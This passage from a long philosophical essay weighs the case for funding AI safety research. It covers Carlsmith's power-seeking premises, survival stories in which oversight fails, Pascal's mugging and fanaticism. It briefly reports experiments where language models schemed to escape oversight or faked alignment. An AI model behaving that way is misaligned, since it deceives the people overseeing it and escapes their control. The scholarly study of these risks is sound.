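In the comments under the post, a reader called fergusq disputes the opening premise. He argues that any given decade has far less than a 1 per cent chance of being the decade of superintelligence, and that present language models are not evidence to the contrary because they lack abilities that general intelligence requires. He notes that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and that a century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

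Chappell replies that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it could come soon. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99 per cent sure of hitting an obstacle and still given rapid success a 1 per cent chance. The reply seems right. Averaging over all decades gives a low figure only if one ignores what is happening in this one. A 25 per cent chance of superintelligence over the next century, spread evenly, already gives the next decade about 2.5 per cent. But fergusq can accept the method and still put the chance below 1 per cent if he has good grounds for thinking that present techniques will not come close to producing superintelligence.

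Chappell's conclusion is modest. He leaves open what form the response should take, and a government could satisfy him by funding a research programme and taking some precautions while spending far more on malaria.

### What present lives are worth

About 8 billion people are alive today. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them die, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

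which is more than the number of people who die of all causes in a year. This calculation needs a 1 per cent chance of extinction. With the figures in the earlier example, 1 per cent for building a superintelligence and 10 per cent for extinction if someone does, the expected number is 8 million.

Either number is enormous, but a donor can only buy a reduction in it. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred. If the risk to everyone now alive is 1 per cent, that money saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, compared with $4,000 for bednets. If the risk is only their cautious 0.1 per cent, the cost rises to $12,500 and bednets are the better buy. So a defender of AI safety who leaves out future generations has to argue that the risk is above roughly 0.3 per cent, even accepting the guess about what the money can achieve.

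Governments apply a less demanding test. American agencies assess safety rules by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies this method to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people.

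They use Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Since the world's population will stay under 9 billion for the next decade, they put each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe at no less than five-ninths of the chance that it happens. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent risk of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

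Shulman and Thornley then list measures against all three dangers, among them research on AI alignment, and estimate that the whole set would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points:

0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 American lives

At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these are worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7 per cent a year, a high rate for the purpose, reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a cut of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

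The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment about a large set of worlds that differ only in the respects we are uncertain about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, and call this a low bar, but do not try to prove it. The figure also covers the whole package, of which work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion. Under the same cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. That is a low bar, but nobody has measured whether safety research meets it.

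A project can also pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. One that saves American lives for $7 million each just passes, although the same money spent on bednets would save 1,750 times as many people. Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis for a different reason. They think the argument from astronomical stakes goes too far, because a government that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject this. A policy based on what people will pay for their own safety is more likely to last.

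The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of national output every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, Jones finds that at least 1 per cent a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The risk he considers is broader than a hostile superintelligence. Gilson (2026), describing the work for Stanford's business school, gives as one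 of two worst cases a person who uses AI to make a virus that kills everyone.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that counting only present lives also gives a reason to hurry, since a superintelligence might keep people now alive from dying of old age. Suppose a woman can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 400 with one that turns out well. Even if building it had an 80 per cent chance of killing her at once, her life expectancy would rise from 40 more years to 80 (0.2 × 400). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops models of this kind and compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for existing people, but cautions that the best timing overall depends on other important factors he leaves out. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the call to accelerate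 abhorrent in present circumstances.

The comparison to surgery leaves the case for safety research intact, because the same woman gains four expected years for each percentage point that research takes off the risk. But it weakens the case for delay, and supporters of a pause who count only people alive today need to explain why the sick and the old should wait.

### Six steps to catastrophe

All these calculations depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Ord's 10 per cent is the product of two guesses, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the question into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, assuming the ones before it were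 true.

| Premise | Probability (per cent) | Product so far (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform humans at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65 | 65 |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80 | 52 |
| Making such systems safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40 | 21 |
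| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65 | 14 |
| This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 | 5.4 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 |

Carlsmith thus arrived at about 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent, the figure that Shulman and Thornley report. Certainty about the opening premise alone would have raised the product to only 7.9 per cent, so he must also have grown more pessimistic about what happens after someone can build such systems. The original figures predate ChatGPT, and the estimate is now mainly of interest for its method, which lets critics identify exactly which premise they dispute. For example, someone who lowers only the 40 per cent for the difficulty of safe design, to 4 per cent, gets a total of 0.5 per cent.

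### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the opposite side. A story of destruction always sounds speculative, they say, but anyone who expects humanity to survive must also have some story in mind. They identify four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The money and talent now going into the field count against this, and millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of weapons and much of the economy, might be dangerous enough.
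- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. Each country or company gains by carrying on while others stop, and the ban has to last.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. Competition for resources, and human attempts to control the systems, would push towards conflict.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

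Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that a technical plateau fails, times the chance that a cultural plateau fails given that, and so on down the list. If each failure has a probability of 50 per cent, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6 per cent. If each has a probability of 90 per cent, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. An optimist who puts each failure at 10 per cent gets one in ten thousand. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each route and by a factor of 6,561 on the answer.

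Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent and that optimists need very strong opinions to get below that. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75 per cent chance of working if the plateaus fail. But ordinary opinions are enough when the optimism is spread over all four routes. Giving each a 53 per cent chance of success puts the risk below 5 per cent, and giving each 69 per cent puts it below 1 per cent. The supposed race that stands in the way of a cultural plateau, for instance, may be less fixed than it looks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, which would leave some room for an agreement.

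The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's run to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues, who count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, consider a few thousand years. Much of their doubt about oversight comes from the length of that period. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 95 per cent over three thousand years but only 1 per cent over ten. Someone can therefore accept their estimate of 6 per cent, or even 66 per cent, and still think the next few decades fairly safe.

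### How much the multiplication proves

Both methods multiply several factors together, so a small bias in every factor becomes a large one in the product. Suppose someone thinks each of six premises is 95 per cent likely but says 80 to avoid sounding dogmatic. She reports a combined probability of 26 per cent, when her real opinions imply 74. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it makes estimates based on long chains of premises too low.

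Correlation between the steps can have the same effect. Two events that each have a 50 per cent chance will both happen 25 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 50 per cent of the time if they always occur together. Carlsmith allows for this by making each probability conditional on the steps before it, as do Cappelen and colleagues. This makes the formula correct, but anyone filling it in still has to consider what the earlier steps would reveal. If developers have built extremely powerful systems and failed to align them, then the problem was very hard or the developers were careless, and either would make oversight more likely to fail. A person who enters 50 per cent for every failure may not have taken this into account.

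Leaving out possibilities distorts the two calculations in opposite directions. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power, so the total risk from AI, including deliberate misuse and other routes, would be higher than his figure. The estimate from survival stories is too high if it omits a route to survival, as the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out. His example is a world in which many superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, since it would be odd if he stayed away for an unlisted reason. But people have experience of friends missing parties and none of surviving superintelligence,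 so a list of survival stories is much more likely to be incomplete. Adding one more route with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve the estimate from 6 per cent to 3.

A more serious problem arises when each factor is a guess. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might answer every question with "50 per cent". If she divides the path to catastrophe into two steps, as Ord did, she gets 25 per cent. With Carlsmith's six steps, she gets 1.6 per cent. With four survival stories, all of which must fail for catastrophe to occur, she gets 6 per cent. If she thinks humanity survives only if four precautions all succeed, she gets a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. She knows equally little each time, so the answers differ only because she has divided the question differently.

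All four answers are above 1 per cent, but this may not help Chappell, because a sceptic could find ten steps, and ten steps at 50 per cent each would give about 0.1 per cent. The figures from Carlsmith and from Cappelen and colleagues are only as reliable as the evidence for each step. The two methods are useful for showing which opinions someone must hold to consider the risk negligible.

### Large, but neither neglected nor tractable

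A large risk can still be a poor choice for more research. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good, often judge a cause by its importance, its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (how much additional work would help). In his reply to Chappell, fergusq argues that AI risk would fail on neglectedness and tractability even if superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of arriving within a decade. Major companies, many other organisations and some governments already take the risk seriously, he says, and universities almost everywhere study AI. He also argues that because the dangerous technology does not exist, researchers can't study it and legislators don't know what to regulate. He thinks most AI safety research has no measurable effect on the risk.

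Chappell answered that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment on this. His premises do not settle it either, since calling for precautions means assuming that useful ones exist.

Others have offered partial answers. Neglect is better measured by how much good the next dollar would do than by how much attention a subject gets. Jones's 1 per cent of national output would be roughly $300 billion a year in the United States, and a famous subject can still receive far less than that. On tractability, Cappelen and colleagues point to experiments in which existing models schemed to escape oversight or pretended to be aligned. If a superintelligence would behave similarly, researchers can start on the problem now, though the degree of similarity is disputed. Some preparation also does not require knowing how a future system will be designed. Rendall and colleagues recommend that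 the United States avoid provoking a race with China, which diplomats can work on today.

Some safety work could backfire, however. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But a donor who thinks a ban is the most likely way to survive should consider paying for plans for getting legislation passed after the next accident, while a donor who puts more hope in alignment or oversight should fund technical research. Believing that catastrophe is likely isn't enough to decide which of these to fund.

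The best reply to the objection that the work is intractable is that it does not need to be very likely to succeed to be worth funding. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it has just a 1 in 65,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A $1 million grant is a ten-thousandth of that sum, so at the same rate it needs a 1 in 650 million chance. A defender who refused to argue from a tiny probability of catastrophe then has to explain why it is acceptable to argue from a tiny probability that her own grant will matter.

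## Objections to expected-value reasoning at very small probabilities

Someone may accept that a one in 650 million chance of averting a catastrophe is worth $1 million in expectation and still not want to pay for it. She may distrust the estimate, or she may accept it but deny that a large enough benefit can make up for any probability, however small. Philosophers usually discuss the second objection using a story about a robbery.

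### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger still.

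Almost everyone would keep the five dollars, but this is hard to justify by expected value. Yudkowsky considered an ideal reasoner who assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a story that takes ten more digits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. Magic powers take many digits to describe, so the threat is extremely improbable. But adding an arrow to the number of victims takes only a few digits, and it increases that number far more than it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let one such threat override all its other concerns. He was sure nobody should pay, but admitted he could not say what was wrong with the reasoning.

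Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the man can and will keep whatever promise he makes. So the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸), and Pascal's expected gain in happy days is

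10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over his wallet. He can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, because everything in the offer is finite.

Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to value every extra happy day as much as the last, without limit, and to be indifferent to risk. If the mugger's price is c and the probability that he pays is p, someone with those preferences should accept any promise worth more than c/p. Pascal could avoid this conclusion by setting p to zero, but then no evidence could change his mind, not even seeing the mugger rise into the air.

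A better reply would be to deny that p is the same for every promise. Pascal does this with money, giving the mugger perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of bringing him 100 livres and a much lower chance of bringing 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger, oddly, does not object. If Pascal's credence fell at least tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, raising the promise would never help the mugger. This is reasonable for money, since few thieves have 20,000 livres, but less clearly so for magic, since a man who really can create happy days from nothing might find a thousand quadrillion no harder than one quadrillion.

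Pascal might also reply that paying is just as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Yudkowsky thinks a similar reply works against the original wager, where every possible god has a rival who rewards the opposite behaviour. With finite stakes, the reply works only if the probabilities cancel exactly. Suppose Pascal thinks that paying would save 10³⁰ people with probability 10⁻¹⁶, and that the probability of its killing the same number is lower by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻²², which multiplied by 10³⁰ still gives an expected gain of a hundred million lives.

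Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and to tiny but realistic credences that everyday actions will affect it. Bostrom's own larger calculation of astronomical stakes uses a similarly tiny number, a reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰, which is ten thousand times smaller than Pascal's credence in the mugger.

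### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Fanaticism is the general principle behind the mugging. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any chance, however tiny, and any certain good, however great, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the certain good. Anyone who follows expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is committed to this view. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* to show that giving up expected value is not enough to avoid fanaticism.

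God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 per cent |
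| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045 per cent |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades she is almost certain to die that night. Each trade looked like a bargain, yet together they cost her a year of life. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

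- It is reckless, their word for what Wilkinson calls fanatical, and approves of giving up the sure year for the last ticket or one like it.
- It is timid, so that at some point a tiny drop in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

If the theory is not timid, there is always a prize large enough to make the next trade an improvement. If it is also transitive, a series of these improvements makes the last ticket better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

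Timidity seems the natural choice, but the easiest way to get it, which is to suppose that value has an upper limit, has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose that ten billion happy years come very close to the limit, and that the outcome depends on a coin toss. Under option A, heads gives ten billion happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. Under option B, heads gives 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. Someone who believes in the limit must prefer A to avoid the extra second of misery. She must also let remote events affect her choices. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost no value.

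Recklessness has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value would therefore give back any prize she won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, including those that do not use expected value.

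They also show, with very weak further assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. This is awkward for the argument from astronomical stakes, because a future of 10⁵² lives is finite, and a reckless person would have to give it up for the slightest extra chance of eternal life in heaven. A defender who accepts recklessness to justify research on superintelligence may therefore have to put the pursuit of eternal life ahead of that research.

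### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. More recently, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas J. J. Smith have defended versions of this proposal.

Smith argues that nobody can give every possible outcome an exact probability, so any rule for choosing must allow a margin of error. We may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so we should also be allowed to ignore outcomes within a small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning applies to the new rule. If people may ignore anything below some margin, they should also be allowed to ignore things slightly above it, and repeating this step could lead them to ignore everything. He adds that Smith prefers a version in which the margin can shrink to fit the choice at hand, which doesn't rule out fanaticism.

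A common defence of expected value is that following it gives the best results on average over a long series of choices. Monton argues that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a one in a quadrillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this is persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for choices about the good of the world, which depends on the decisions of countless people. If they all follow expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. This reply requires an enormous number of people. If ten billion people each took 100,000 gambles like the devil's last ticket, the chance of even one success would be less than one in a million.

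Anyone who ignores small probabilities also has to choose a threshold. Suppose she chooses one in a million. She then ignores any prize whose probability is just below that, however great the prize, but takes it seriously if the probability is just above, so a negligible difference in probability can reverse her decision. She must still give up any certain good, however large, for a 1.1-in-a-million chance of a big enough prize.

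The way she groups outcomes also matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Ten years contain about 5.3 million minutes, so if the risk is spread evenly, the chance that the catastrophe begins in any given minute is about two in a billion. If she applied the threshold to each minute separately, she would ignore the whole danger, although she would take it seriously if she treated it as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example in which ten years of happy life can count as one outcome or as many slightly different ones.

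They suggest a repair called tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and disregards the extremes at each end, up to a total probability equal to the threshold, except to break ties. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe then counts however finely one divides it. But the threshold is still sharp, so a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

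### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into a kind of computer that might run in the distant future of the universe, with a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson grants that most people would buy the nets, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. Studies have found that jurors are just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a one in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance is one in a million. In another study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one without risk.

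He then asks what someone who rejects fanaticism must say about gambles of different sizes. Suppose she thinks that a one in a billion chance of saving lives is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however many lives the gamble might save. Is such a gamble ever better than saving one life for certain?

If she says yes, there is some number N such that a one in a billion chance of saving N lives is better than saving one life for sure. But she must deny that a one in a billion chance of saving 1,000 × N lives is better than saving 1,000 for sure. The odds are the same, so her preference has changed only because both numbers of lives were multiplied by 1,000.

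If she says no, and gives the same answer for even smaller certain goods, she avoids this inconsistency. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Tail discounting has the same problem at its threshold.

Wilkinson also argues that if a donor rejects fanaticism because she thinks value has an upper limit, her choice of charity can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so she may need to study Egyptology before she donates. He adds that many people who reject fanaticism must also reject a ranking of two options that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

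These objections make it hard to reject fanaticism as a general principle, but they give much less support to any particular long shot. According to fanaticism, some prize is large enough to justify taking a one in a billion chance at it. Judging whether a given research grant offers a prize that large requires estimates of the future, which Wilkinson's argument does not provide. He also assumes that the value of a world is the sum of the value in all its lives, although he thinks similar problems arise on other views.

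### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to keep the advice that expected value gives in ordinary cases while avoiding Pascal's mugging. He starts from the principle, which is hard to reject, that people must not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a 50 per cent chance of €20 dominates a 50 per cent chance of €10. Tarsney proposes that people may choose any option that is not dominated.

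This seems too permissive at first. For example, one option might save one life for certain, while a gamble has a 50 per cent chance of saving ten. The gamble saves five lives in expectation, but neither option dominates the other, because the sure option gives a better chance of saving at least one person and the gamble gives a better chance of saving at least two.

Tarsney found that uncertainty about the rest of the world can settle the matter. Someone who cares about total value does not know how much of it the world will contain, whatever she does. Consider the chance that the world will contain at least some particular number of good lives. Suppose that, without her help, every possible small shortfall from that number has the same probability, q. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the world would otherwise be exactly one life short, so it raises the chance of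 reaching the number by q. The gamble works half the time, and when it does, it makes up any shortfall from one to ten. It therefore raises the chance by

½ × 10q = 5q

If the gamble does better at every level in this way, it dominates and she has to take it. Whether it dominates depends on the exact shape of her uncertainty.

Long shots are different because a gamble that works with probability p cannot raise the chance of reaching any level of value by more than p, however big the prize. If saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching some level by one in a million, and Pascal's mugger can raise it by at most one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's offer doesn't dominate saving the life. Tarsney's principle therefore permits Pascal either to keep his wallet or to hand it over.

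The principle therefore gives most of the same advice as expected value but leaves the extreme gambles optional. There is no fixed threshold, because the result depends on how uncertain a person is about everything else, and this uncertainty can also favour long shots. If a woman's estimates of how many people will ever live range over 10¹⁸ or more, the threshold q may be around 10⁻¹⁸, and a one in a billion chance is far above that. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* uses Tarsney's result to argue against the common view that speculative research is too much of a gamble.

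Tarsney acknowledges that it seems implausible at first that background uncertainty could affect what a person must do, but he defends the idea. He also assumes that people can assign precise probabilities to everything relevant to their decision, so his principle doesn't help someone who can't.

### Shrinking unreliable estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator, objected to the estimates themselves. He had met donors who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. In his view, they gave a rough guess as much weight as a careful measurement.

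Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. He describes a beer-rating site that adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. With the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews scores 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews scores 4.70.

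The imaginary reviews act as a prior, an opinion that one holds before seeing the new evidence. For charities, Karnofsky suggests a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The unit is the ordinary variation in how much good an action does. If someone then offers an estimate X, whose error is also normal and has a standard deviation of s, the best adjusted estimate is

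X ÷ (1 + s²)

Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 10 ÷ 2 = 5. If the error is also 10, the same estimate becomes 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001. When the error grows in proportion to the claim, a more extravagant claim counts for less, so the mugger weakens his case by raising his offer.

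This differs from giving the estimate a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless. A donor who does that still counts 0.01 per cent of the claimed value, so a large enough claim will persuade her. Karnofsky thinks such adjustments look cautious but are far too small.

Choosing the best-looking of many options gives a person another reason to shrink her estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option she chooses will usually turn out worse than she estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose 100 projects are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, and all of it is error. People looking for the most valuable cause face the same problem, and the causes with the roughest estimates are the most likely to rank first by luck.

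The extreme result depends on the normal prior, however, which makes a value 1,000 standard deviations from the average so improbable that hardly any evidence could establish it. A fat-tailed prior gives extreme values more probability. Suppose that 99.8 per cent of actions follow Karnofsky's normal prior, but one in a thousand does 1,000 units of good and one in a thousand does 1,000 units of harm. The average is still zero, but the estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 is now adjusted to about 1.4 instead of 0.001. The action is still almost certainly an ordinary one, but the estimate makes it about seven times as likely to do 1,000 units of good as 1,000 units of harm, so the two extremes no longer cancel out.

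A few actions probably achieve vastly more than the rest. In a comment under the post, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value) fits the mugging. He added that some health programmes save so much money that they cost almost nothing, which makes their cost-effectiveness arbitrarily high. Karnofsky himself thinks nobody can reasonably write down the right prior for charity, and he trusts his intuitions more than his formula. The demand for better evidence still holds. A donor who hears that $1 billion would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred should treat this as a rough guess and ask how many similar guesses have turned out to be right.

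### The danger and the grant

These objections all concern very small probabilities or poorly supported estimates, but the probability of an AI catastrophe may not be very small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone now alive, and that a $1 million grant would lower this chance by one in a billion. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would still count the 1 per cent risk, but would ignore the grant's effect on it.

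| | The catastrophe | The grant averting it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion |
| Compared with the threshold | 10,000 times above | 1,000 times below |
| Present lives, in expectation | 80 million lost | 8 saved |

Worries about Pascal's mugging give no reason to dismiss the danger from superintelligence. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. Yudkowsky, who introduced the example, has urged people working on existential risk not to argue from low probabilities of large effects.

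The $1 million grant saves eight lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, while the same money spent on bednets saves about 250 people. A donor who counts only people now alive should therefore prefer bednets on ordinary expected value, with no special rule for small probabilities. If she also counts the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the grant saves 100,000 lives in expectation, far more than bednets. Whether she accepts fanaticism matters in this second case, because the argument for the grant then depends on a tiny marginal probability of affecting a huge future.

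A donor who ignores small probabilities can still support the grant. If she applies her threshold to outcomes, as tail discounting does, she keeps the catastrophe in her calculation, because its probability is close to 1 per cent with or without the grant. The one-in-a-billion difference the grant makes to that probability then counts in full. In the mugger's case, the promised reward has a probability of one in 10 quadrillion even if Pascal pays, so she ignores it. To dismiss the grant, she has to apply the threshold to the difference she makes. Someone persuaded by Monton's point that we live only once might well do so, since she worries that her own money will probably achieve nothing.

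But ignoring small differences can be disastrous when many people do it. Suppose a programme of 10,000 grants of $1 million each would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If each grant contributes equally, it lowers the risk by one in two million, which is below the threshold. If all 10,000 donors keep their money for that reason, they give up 40 million lives in expectation to save $10 billion, or $250 a life. They could avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole programme, but then they would have to decide which grants belong to it, which is the same grouping problem as before.

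Voting works in much the same way, as the Forum's entry notes. If one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate is worth €100 to each of 50 million people, the vote's expected value to them is €500 in total. Few people would call it fanatical to vote for that reason.

Pooling contributions does not make any of them more effective, though. If each $1 million lowers the risk by only one in a billion, 10,000 grants would lower it from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. Halving the risk would take five million grants, or $5 trillion. Donors could save about thirty times as many people alive today by spending the same money on bednets. The collective reply answers the objection that a single contribution is too small to count, but it does not show that the whole programme is a good use of money.

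The reply also doesn't help when all the contributions depend on the same improbable assumption. If a million people gave the mugger their wallets, he would be no more likely to have magic powers, and they would almost certainly all lose their money. AI safety grants can share assumptions in the same way. If there is only a one in 1,000 chance that some line of research could ever make a superintelligence safe, funding more people to pursue it doesn't raise that chance.

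The reply also depends on the danger itself being reasonably probable. For someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, a grant may have a tiny probability of success mainly because it is a small part of a large effort, like a single vote in an election. Someone else may give the scenario only a one in a billion chance. By that estimate, even a programme that removed the risk completely would save an expected eight of the people now alive, whatever it cost.

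## The case for suspending judgement

All the calculations so far need a probability, whether 1 per cent or one in a billion. Some people who have thought about the scenario decline to give one, or object to anyone acting on it, for different reasons. They may have no opinion about what a superintelligence would do, or they may have one but think a government has no right to legislate on the basis of it.

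### Suspension, disbelief and a credence of one-half

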